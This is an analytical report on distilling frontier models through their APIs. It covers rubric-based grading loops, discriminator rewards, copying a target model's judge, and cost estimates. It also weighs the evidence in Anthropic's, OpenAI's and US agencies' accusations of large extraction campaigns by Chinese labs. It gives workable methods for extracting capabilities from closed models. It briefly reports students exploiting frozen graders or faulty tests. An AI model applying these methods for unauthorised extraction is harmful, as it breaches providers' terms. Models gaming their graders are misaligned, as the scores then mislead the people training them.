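An extractor that has gained most of what it can from imitation will probably turn to RL, which needs tasks and a way to score the results. A short program can score mathematics problems with known answers, but no such program can judge whether medical advice is good. A stronger model can often judge this reasonably well. It can also write new tasks, clean training data and write code for the training system. These uses help the extractor even if the student never trains on the teacher's answers.

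### One round of grading

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, built a grading loop that needs only text from the teacher. Their student was Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, and their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat. Each question goes through five steps:

1. The student writes eight attempts, and the teacher writes four answers of its own.
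2. The teacher reads all twelve and writes a rubric, a list of 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5.
3. In a separate request for each attempt, the teacher checks it against the rubric, without seeing its own four answers.
4. The attempt's score is the total weight of the criteria it passes, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
5. RL strengthens the attempts that beat the average of their group and weakens the others.

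One problem is to find a whole number n such that n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is a multiple of 2024. No such n exists, because the first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so the sum is odd and can't be a multiple of 2024. One attempt included part of this argument, while another consisted of a made-up derivation and a guess of 337.

| Criterion | Weight | Partial solution | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
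| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | yes | yes |
| Notices that an odd number cannot be a multiple of 2024 | 5 | no | no |
| Factorises the first three terms correctly | 4 | yes | no |
| Each step follows from the last | 5 | yes | no |
| Contains no invented or guessed numbers | 3 | yes | no |
| Score | 22 | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

When the grader gave each attempt a single overall mark instead, the honest attempt got 0.70 and the guess got 0.55, a much smaller gap. The rubric is still lenient, since the partial solution scored 0.77 without the main argument. This leniency does little harm if better attempts score higher, because RL only compares attempts within the group.

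The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 24.2% to 65.0%. The teacher scored 80.8%, so the student recovered 72% of the gap. However, the student's scores come from a mode in which Qwen3-4B answers without first reasoning at length. With reasoning switched on, it scored 70.4% before any training, and grading added only 5.0 points. Most of the larger gain therefore probably came from an ability the student already had. The training questions also came with known answers, so an extractor could have run ordinary RL without a teacher. Hong and colleagues did not include that baseline.

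The gains outside mathematics were small. Hong and colleagues also trained students on 20,000 science questions and on 20,000 medical ones. Without the reasoning mode, these students gained 0.8 points on GPQA and 1.6 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, although the teacher had started 43 and 9.5 points ahead. The student receives only a score, not the rubric behind it, so a low score can't supply a fact that the student lacks.

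### Correcting the student's own attempts

SFT shows a student only the teacher's text, so the student gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the teacher correct text that the student wrote. In the standard version, the teacher reads an attempt y and computes the probability q that it would have given to each token. Training then reduces the average, over many attempts, of

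$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})-\log q(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, that token adds 3.9 to the sum, and training makes the student less likely to write it. A token that both give 50% adds nothing. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) points out that this gives the student feedback on every token, whereas an RL reward is one number for the whole attempt.

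The best-known comparison is in the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. According to the account in *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), on-policy distillation scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.0% for training on the teacher's text, and used a tenth as much computation as RL. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a replication that matched RL's results with a fraction of the computation.

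Alibaba owned the teacher and could read its probabilities. An extractor could do the same with an open-weight teacher, but a closed API does not normally return probabilities for text that the student wrote. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a paper from Microsoft, tried to replace them. They collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat and trained a second model, the discriminator D, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the discriminator learns by reducing

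$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

where σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. The student's reward is its own score from D, so it improves by writing answers that the discriminator finds harder to tell from the teacher's. The discriminator keeps learning too. Chi and colleagues call the method generative adversarial distillation (GAD). It needs no new queries during training because the discriminator runs on the extractor's own computers.

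GPT-4o rated the students' answers to everyday chat prompts. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | SFT on the teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The largest student overtook its teacher, but it had started only 1.7 points behind. Its answers were a third longer than the teacher's, and both people and models often rate longer answers higher even when they are no better. Human raters also preferred the GAD students in most comparisons, but the 2023 imitation studies showed that raters can be judging style.

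GAD did much worse on mathematics. When Hong and colleagues tried it with their 4-billion-weight student, it raised the student's AIME 2024 score by 3.4 points, while the rubrics raised it by 40.9. They suspect that the discriminator could tell the student from the teacher so easily that it stopped distinguishing the student's better attempts from its worse ones.

Rubrics preserve much more of the benefit. Hong and colleagues repeated their experiment with an open-weight teacher, which let them compare text with probabilities. Across four mathematics contests, the student recovered 4% of the gap through SFT, 42% through standard on-policy distillation and 74% through rubrics. They argue that rubrics did better than standard distillation because the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to whether an attempt is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the rubric score ranked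 the correct one higher 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance.

It is too early to conclude that text is generally better than probabilities. The Qwen3 result shows that a student can learn a great deal from probabilities, and another probability-based method in the comparison scored lower than in its original paper, which used different data and test settings. But at least in mathematics, an extractor can still correct a student's own attempts without access to probabilities.

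### Copying the ability to judge

An extractor can also train its own grader and stop paying for the teacher's. For JudgeStealer, Sun and colleagues asked a target model to score three answers to each question from 1 to 10, then trained a small student to predict the scores. The extractor can also use the scores to infer which of two answers the target prefers and how it would rank all three, without extra queries. This works because strong judges are fairly consistent. Comparisons inferred from their scores matched the ones they made directly 88.7% of the time.

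To save queries, the method picks questions that differ from earlier ones and on which the student is uncertain or easily biased, for example by padding that makes an answer longer. The runs against GPT-5.4 used 600 queries. The table shows how often a student with 1.7 billion weights agreed with each target, in percent:

| Target | Same score | Within one point | Same choice between two answers | Same ranking of three |
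|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0 | 67.0 | 81.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.3 | 64.0 | 85.8 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 | 71.7 |

The fifth target was UniRRM, a model built to provide rewards for RL. On a different set of prompts, the student picked the same best answer as UniRRM 79.7% of the time. Larger students copied GPT-5.4 better, and one with 32 billion weights made the same choice between two answers about 91% of the time.

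These numbers measure fidelity, but a copied judge that agrees with its target most of the time could still be a poor trainer. RL pushes a student towards whatever its grader overrates, which may be a kind of answer the grader rarely saw in training. When Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator, their student was exploiting it after about 300 training steps with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. An extractor might therefore need fresh judgements from the target as the student changes.

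### Writing tasks, cleaning data and programming

A good task from the teacher can be more useful to the student than a good answer. If the teacher writes a programming exercise with tests, the student can attempt it hundreds of times, and the tests will score every attempt without another query to the teacher. The student also isn't limited by the teacher's own solution, because any program that passes the tests earns the reward. This only works if the tests are sound, since a student may learn to pass a faulty test without solving the problem.

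Tasks for agents, which use tools over many steps, take more work to create. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* describes how Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, created simulated tools that keep track of earlier actions, invented users with different ways of talking, recorded a model's attempts to help them, and had a language model pick out the successful attempts. An extractor without such a system could have a frontier model write much of it.

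Anthropic has reported several cases of this wider kind of extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests from DeepSeek that had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect as a reward model for RL. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more examples from later in the year:

- Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, had Claude judge model outputs, score and filter training data, and tidy up reasoning traces. Claude also wrote tasks, solutions and tests. In a separate campaign, Zhipu turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises, had another US company's model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions.
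- Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild programming environments from recorded coding sessions and to judge the quality of some answers.
- Alibaba used it to help develop training environments for RL and for research on model design.
- SenseTime had it write the code for a distillation pipeline, then launch and monitor training runs.

Anthropic attributes these campaigns with high confidence, but it is an interested party and does not say how much this work improved the resulting models. Claude's contribution is especially hard to judge for programming. SenseTime presumably had engineers who could write a training pipeline, and an open-weight model could have helped them, so Claude may mainly have saved them time. A stronger model used as a grader offers more than saved time when it can spot errors that nothing else available to the extractor would catch.

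### Whether a frontier grader is affordable

Nathan Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest models as teachers during RL. He argues that the improvement would be modest because graders in RL are messy, and that nobody can afford to use a model like Claude Fable that way.

A rough calculation can test the point about price. It uses the Fable 5.2 prices from the earlier estimate for a million queries, and assumes that a question and its rubric total 1,000 tokens. The large RL run, like the one that produced DeepSeek's R1-Zero, has 5.3 million attempts.

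| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one | Cost of a large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a full solution | 500 | 8,000 | $0.324 | $324,000 for 1 million |
| Grade a full attempt, verdict only | 9,000 | 100 | $0.076 | about $400,000 for 5.3 million |
| Grade a full attempt after 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 9,000 | 2,100 | $0.156 | about $830,000 for 5.3 million |
| Grade only a 500-token final answer | 1,500 | 100 | $0.016 | about $85,000 for 5.3 million |

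Having the teacher grade an attempt costs about a quarter as much as having it write a solution, because grading uses mostly input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. But RL needs many attempts at each question, and grading 16 of them costs $1.22, nearly four times the price of one solution. The whole run costs somewhat more than a million written solutions, which a well-funded company could still afford.

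The cost depends heavily on the design. The table assumes that the extractor already has a rubric for each question. In Hong and colleagues' loop, the teacher also writes four solutions and reads twelve texts, which would cost about $2.70 per question with eight attempts at these lengths and prices. Writing the rubric from the question alone is far cheaper and still brought their student to 60.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 65.0% for the full method. They estimated the cost of a whole run of about 136,000 graded attempts at only $1,500, presumably because their texts were shorter and their models cheaper. Grading 5.3 million agent attempts of 80,000 tokens each would cost about $3.5 million. Half-price batch requests would rarely help, because each training step has to wait for the scores.

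Lambert's point about messy graders is harder to answer. Random errors partly cancel out over many attempts, and even a single overall mark, without a rubric, brought the mathematics student to 62.5%. Consistent errors, such as rewarding formatting tricks or keywords, do not cancel out. Hong and colleagues saw students earn high scores this way in fewer than 2% of attempts, but their rubrics always included a heavily weighted check on the final answer. Medical advice and essays, where an extractor most needs a grader, often have no single final answer to check. The small gains in science and medicine suggest Lambert is right that the improvement there is modest.

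An extractor who pays for a grader also has to pay for the student to generate all its own attempts. According to Interconnects, this accounts for most of RL's computing cost.

The DeepSeek case fits Lambert's view that such requests served a small experiment or helped to start an internal model. Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges for all of DeepSeek's purposes, enough to grade less than 3% of the attempts in a run like R1-Zero's. But that is 250 times as many as Sun and colleagues needed to roughly copy GPT-5.4's judgement. A lab that wanted a frontier grader for RL could buy a few thousand judgements, train its own grader on them, and return to the API only when the student began to exploit that grader.

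## What the reported campaigns took and how much it helped

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, one of the smaller counts among a series of accusations against Chinese AI companies. By September, it had attributed over 12 million exchanges in a two-week period to DeepSeek and over 151 million in a three-month period to Alibaba. If these counts are roughly right, some companies have collected far more text than any of the experiments described so far used. It is much harder to tell how far that text improved their models.

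### What the accusers reported

Anthropic published its first counts on 23 February 2026 and added five more in its September report on misuse. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory that month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* dates to 8 September. OpenAI described a campaign against its own models on 30 September, and Johnson (2026) reported the numbers in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which accompanies an October 2026 report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, gives an earlier count for Alibaba.

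Every attribution in the table is the accuser's own.

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Volume | Target skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, censored answers to political questions |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
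| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding as an agent, tool use |
| Anthropic, June, cited by SCSP | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Reasoning traces for agentic tasks, software engineering, low-level code, long tasks |
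| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Reasoning traces |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, coding sessions |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, cyber skills |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Coding sessions, data for SFT and RL |
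| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot, for a "core cluster" of the activity | July 2026 | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | Hidden reasoning |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | Since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens, millions of requests | Reasoning, coding, agentic tasks, writing and others |

Google has reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests against its Gemini models and blames companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

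The two Alibaba counts overlap by about five weeks, so they can't be added together. The five campaigns in Anthropic's September report total about 190 million exchanges. SCSP's headline total of 44.8 million is much lower because it covers only the February and June disclosures. The periods also differ a lot in length. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days average about 860,000 a day, roughly half Alibaba's average of 1.6 million.

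Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to the three labs through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their platforms. The metadata for Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff, and MiniMax's activity matched the timing of its public product plans. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no evidence connecting its core cluster to Moonshot, and OpenAI is unsure whether all the activity was related. Outsiders cannot check either company's logs, and SCSP describes Anthropic's counts as allegations without independent verification. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these labs and has used the campaigns to argue for the US limits on chip exports to China, which it has long supported.

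In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of extracting from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The most direct reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said Fable had been public for only two weeks when Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who called the accusation political and reckless and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

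A longer Chinese response, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accuses the United States of a double standard. It argues that nobody called it theft when American researchers trained models such as Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models. It also cites Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this example is weaker because Moonshot had published those weights for others to use. Neither Xian nor the Fudan essay disputes Anthropic's exchange counts, though the essay appeared in May, before the largest counts were published.

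### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so any estimate of the amount of text depends on a guess about their length. Epoch AI assumed that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 100 \text{ billion tokens}$$

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert made a similar estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot combined. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the two labs would have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. For comparison, the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open language model that Lambert helped build, contained 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 billion tokens.

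The same range gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, which is probably far more text than Claude wrote. An agent working on a program sends the model its instructions, the relevant files and the history of its earlier steps, and may get back only a short command. If nine tenths of a 10,000-token exchange were input, Claude would have written about 150 billion tokens for Alibaba. At the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, those exchanges would cost around $17 million, while 1.5 trillion tokens of output would cost $60 million. Alibaba used other Claude models and did not necessarily pay list prices, so these figures only indicate the scale.

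Taken literally, the three agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" would imply an even lower number, about a thousand tokens per exchange, but the phrase is too vague for a reliable calculation.

The earlier information count assumed that a very large campaign would collect 100 billion tokens, which still looks about right for the teacher's own text. Even 3.8 trillion tokens of pure output, at one bit each, would carry less than half of the 8 trillion bits in a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, so extractors would still get skills rather than weights from a campaign that large.

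The number of useful training examples is smaller than the number of exchanges. If an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task and each step counts as one exchange, 151 million exchanges cover about 3 million tasks. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its more than 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period to clean text it had already collected. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests and kept at least some of the answers for training. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 such requests to Claude in one ten-day period.

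Such traffic is untidy, but it gives an extractor good prompts, which are otherwise hard to find, because it comes from people with real problems to solve. Xiaomi, too, had Claude work through coding sessions started by its own users. Even after generous deductions, the larger campaigns probably provided more material than the 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If the benefit was small, a lack of exchanges is therefore unlikely to be the reason, at least for Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

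### Whether distillation is the core of these labs' strategy

The three agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the accused companies' development strategy and that it greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies wanted Claude's and GPT's answers, and a lab with billions of dollars to spend may buy a great many answers even if they help only a little.

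The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of extracted data. Including the price of the queries would hardly change that figure, since a million long answers from Fable 5.2 would cost about $324,000. The agencies' point is stronger if the missing cost is what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a teacher model, but nobody has published an estimate of that.

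Anthropic's evidence is better, though incomplete. It says its own research found that distillation could significantly improve coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is consistent with the published experiments, in which a thousand well-chosen traces greatly raised a capable student model's mathematics score. Anthropic did not say how large the gains were, which student it used, or what the student could have learned from an open-weight teacher.

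Epoch AI tried to put the benefit in terms of computing power. It started from the observation that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and asked whether distillation could make up for such a gap. The R1 students gave wildly different answers on different tests, so Epoch AI looked for cases where a model kept about 95% of its teacher's or rivals' performance across many subjects. It found two rough guides:

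- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit for what distillation contributed.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they come from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests, especially ones that require a lot of factual knowledge.

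From these two cases, Epoch AI guessed that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A company that wants only a narrow skill can save more. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is thin. One case is about training data and the other about model size, and neither converts directly into compute. OpenAI also owned the teacher models, so it could use their full probabilities and hidden reasoning.

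The saving narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader:

$$\text{effective gap} = \frac{\text{leader's compute} \times \text{leader's saving}}{\text{follower's compute} \times \text{follower's saving}}$$

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and distillation makes the follower's compute four times as effective. The effective gap falls from 10 times to 2.5 times. Leaders also routinely distill their own unreleased models, and if this doubles the effectiveness of the leader's compute, the gap is 5 times. Lambert thinks one version of Claude Sonnet overtook the larger Claude Opus for a while largely because Anthropic had distilled it well.

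MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so a shortcut that saved compute only on the final run would leave most of their compute use unchanged. Extraction may help more by giving a company access to its rival's compute, a route Lambert describes. Producing synthetic data takes a lot of computing power (Olmo 3 needed millions of GPU hours for it), and a company that cannot buy enough chips can pay the teacher's owner by the token to do this work.

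In February, Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial. He thought the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve a model after pretraining, but that the DeepSeek data would have a negligible effect. In a later post, he argued that distillation matters less as labs scale up RL. SFT used to provide most of the improvement over a pretrained model, so good text from a stronger teacher helped a lot. Now a larger part of the final performance comes from RL, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts.

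This argument is about distillation's share of the improvement. For example, if SFT on a teacher's text adds 20 points and RL adds 5, the teacher accounts for 80% of the gain. If better RL later adds 30 points instead, the teacher accounts for only 40%, but the student still gets the same 20 points from it. The traces may also make RL more productive, and in OpenAI's cyber tests, much of the traces' advantage over summaries remained after a small amount of RL.

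Lambert's other reason, that open-weight models can now serve as teachers, is more persuasive. A lab that lost access to Claude could use one of them instead, so having Claude helps it less, whatever share of the training the teacher's text makes up. But the very small sample numbers Lambert mentioned for DeepSeek are out of date. Anthropic's September count is 80 times its February count, though much of the new traffic may have been customers' requests.

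Kevin Xu, of the investment firm Interconnected Capital, visited most of the leading Chinese labs. In the newsletter Interconnected, Xu describes their use of distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data. American labs can buy expert-written examples from many vendors, while a Chinese research team told Xu that the local vendors' work was too poor to be worth the time. Xu expected the shortage to matter most to independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, because labs inside large technology companies could draw on data from the parent's other businesses.

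Anthropic's September report doesn't fit this well. Alibaba's campaign was by far the largest, and Xiaomi was also on the list. Xu had acknowledged that large companies might extract too, and a large company may extract the most simply because it can afford to. Still, Claude's answers were evidently of some use to Alibaba even though it had plenty of other data. Xu predicts that an end to extraction would be a temporary setback, after which demand would create a Chinese data industry. This seems plausible for ordinary examples, but less so for hard programming tasks, where good demonstrations are scarce everywhere.

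The Fudan essay also argues, against the agencies, that training on a model's answers does not transfer the model's design or lower running costs. DeepSeek developed its own methods for both and published them, so engineers elsewhere can inspect them. A company that depended on distillation for everything could not have done this. But a company can do good engineering and also rely heavily on a teacher model, and the evidence fits that combination better than a strategy centered on distillation.

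### DeepSeek's teachers and the calendar

Some of the claims about particular models can be checked against release dates, because a model can't be trained on the outputs of a model that doesn't exist yet. According to the three agencies, DeepSeek extracted from twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The next table compares the release dates of ten of the twelve with those of DeepSeek's models.

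| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed teachers that had come out since the previous release in the table |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| R1-0528, an update of R1 | May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, two previews of Gemini 2.5 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any product name. They may refer to small versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

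Most of the models on the list therefore cannot have contributed to the original V3 or R1. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, up to V3.2 in December 2025, the newer models could have contributed to later versions. But the list would still conflict with the dates that the agencies give for the extraction. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek could not have extracted anything from them by the middle of the year. Either the stated period is too short or the list includes models from a later campaign. The advisory also describes R1 as a model from early 2025, which suggests that the agencies meant the original version.

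This matters most for R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only teachers on the list that were certainly available for it, and neither produces long reasoning traces like R1's. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces, according to Interconnects, but o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, is not on the agencies' list. DeepSeek says R1-Zero learned to reason through RL. Text from GPT-4o may have improved V3, the model this training started from, but it is a poor explanation for the reasoning.

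A mistake in a list of dates makes the list unreliable for working out which teacher improved which model, but it does not show that the campaigns never happened.

Anthropic's report has a similar but smaller problem. It says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and it counts 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026. But according to Fudan University, Qwen 3.6 Plus was already attracting record use in early April, so those exchanges can't have gone into it and don't measure what it took to build. Alibaba may have collected other traces earlier, or used the later ones for other models in the series.

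### Whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect unlikely, and Xian joked that the claim would mean Moonshot trained a frontier model in 15 days.

The gap was probably longer than Xian suggested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and posted its weights on 27 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, dates Fable 5's launch to 37 days before K3's, which would be 9 June. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) implies the same date. Xian's date of 1 July may refer to a later stage of Fable 5's release.

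Five weeks is far too short to pretrain a large model, but an extractor can start from an existing one. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, while still training its own model. Fine-tuning can also be quick: the 1,000-example student described earlier needed only 7 GPU hours. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers to a late round of SFT, but it would have had little time for the filtering, retraining and extensive RL that Lambert says turn such data into a strong model. The dates make a large contribution unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

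Anthropic's own report is a better reason for doubt. According to the report, the attributed campaigns targeted Anthropic's Opus models, and only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. Zhipu is the only lab named in it as trying to extract from Fable, and Zhipu gave up. If Moonshot had taken a significant amount of Fable data through an account Anthropic could identify, Anthropic would probably have mentioned it. The agencies may have other information, but they have not published it.

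Moonshot may still have used Claude to train K3. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February, almost five months before K3 appeared. That left plenty of time to train on those, and on whatever Moonshot collected from Opus in May and early June. It is much more plausible that K3 benefited from Claude than that it was trained on Fable. K3's scores fit this too. Raschka found that K3 matched the level the best public US models had reached by about 23 April, 95 days before K3's weights came out. That was around the release of GPT-5.5 and well before Fable 5.

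### Why the lag in months cannot show the effect

Raschka calculates the lag by taking the day an open-weight model becomes available and looking back to the first day on which a public proprietary model scored at least as high. If the open-weight model m comes out on day $t_m$ with a score of $s_m$, and F(t) is the best proprietary score available on day t, then

$$\text{lag}_m = t_m - \min\{t : F(t) \geq s_m\}$$

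The scores come from an index that combines many tests. Some of the results are:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November 2026 to 93 days on 3 December only because 29 days had passed. K3's lag would fall from 95 to 84 days if measured by its launch date rather than the date its weights appeared. If a US company had kept a better model private, as Raschka notes it might, the true lag would be longer.

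A short lag is not a sign of extraction either. Llama 3.1 405B came from an American company with enormous computing resources, and it was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as K3.1 Pro was in 2026. Moonshot and Amazon also differ in their staff, methods, aims and release schedules, so the difference between them doesn't measure the benefit of learning from Claude.

The lag also depends on how fast the frontier improves. A student that is 20 points behind lags by two months if the frontier rises by 10 points a month, but by four months if it rises by 5. A laboratory could therefore get the same benefit from extraction in both periods and still appear to have fallen further behind when the frontier slowed.

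The history of the gap between US and Chinese models shows little about how much extraction helped. SCSP, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines over 50 benchmarks, puts the Chinese frontier about 26 points behind the US one in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025, and about 9 points behind in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns to at least late 2024, so much of the catching up may have come before them, and the gap grew during a year in which they say extraction spread. Probably either other changes mattered more or the gap would have grown further without the extra data. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation.

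What one wants to know is a difference between two lags:

$$\text{effect of extraction} = \text{lag without extraction} - \text{lag with extraction}$$

K3.1 Pro's measured lag was 64 days, but we can't observe how far behind it would have been without any teacher. Extraction gained Moonshot 6 days if the lag would otherwise have been 70 days, and almost six months if it would have been 240.

The gap in compute makes it harder to estimate how much distillation helped. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage in AI compute over China at nine to one. If China is only a few months behind despite that disadvantage, this suggests that something is making up for it. Distillation could be one factor, but so could published research, efficient engineering, chips obtained abroad, and the fact that repeating an achievement is easier than making it first.

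The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides these sources of capability into homegrown ones, such as domestic chips, researchers and data, and ones that come from the United States, such as smuggled chips, purchased training environments and distillation. It argues that the more useful question is how large the gap would be if US companies slowed down. Two labs could both be three months behind today but have different prospects in a slowdown. One that relied heavily on a US teacher model would soon run short of better answers to learn from, while one that relied on its own RL could carry on and catch up. The post singles out distillation because it plausibly has a significant influence and seems relatively easy to reduce.

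### Comparisons that could settle it

A controlled experiment could measure the benefit directly, starting with three copies of one capable open-weight model. One copy would train on Claude's answers, another on an open-weight teacher's answers to the same prompts, and the third on its own correct attempts. All three would then go through the same extensive RL with the same amount of compute. The counterfactual gain from Claude's answers would be the first copy's lead over the better of the other two. Repeating the experiment with 100,000, 1 million and 10 million exchanges would show whether the largest campaigns gained much more than the small ones.

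The accused labs could do this, and may well have done so privately when deciding what to train on. Anthropic and OpenAI could also do it, using their own models as teachers. OpenAI's November experiment had some of the right features, but it didn't include a student with no access to the teacher, so it is better evidence about the value of hiding traces than about the value of access to the model.

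A sudden loss of access would be a natural experiment. Suppose that heavy extractors gained 10 points on a set of tests in the six months before a provider blocked them and 6 points in the six months after, while similar labs that had extracted little gained 10 and then 9. The heavy extractors slowed by 4 points and the others by 1, so losing the teacher would account for about 3 points:

$$(6-10)-(9-10) = -3$$

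The comparison would be more convincing if the slowdown showed up mainly in the skills that the campaigns had targeted, such as agentic coding. It could also test Xu's expectation that independent labs would suffer more than those inside large companies. But Anthropic has named only seven labs, so only a large effect would stand out, and any of the labs could have stockpiled text, switched to another teacher or gained access to more chips at the same time.

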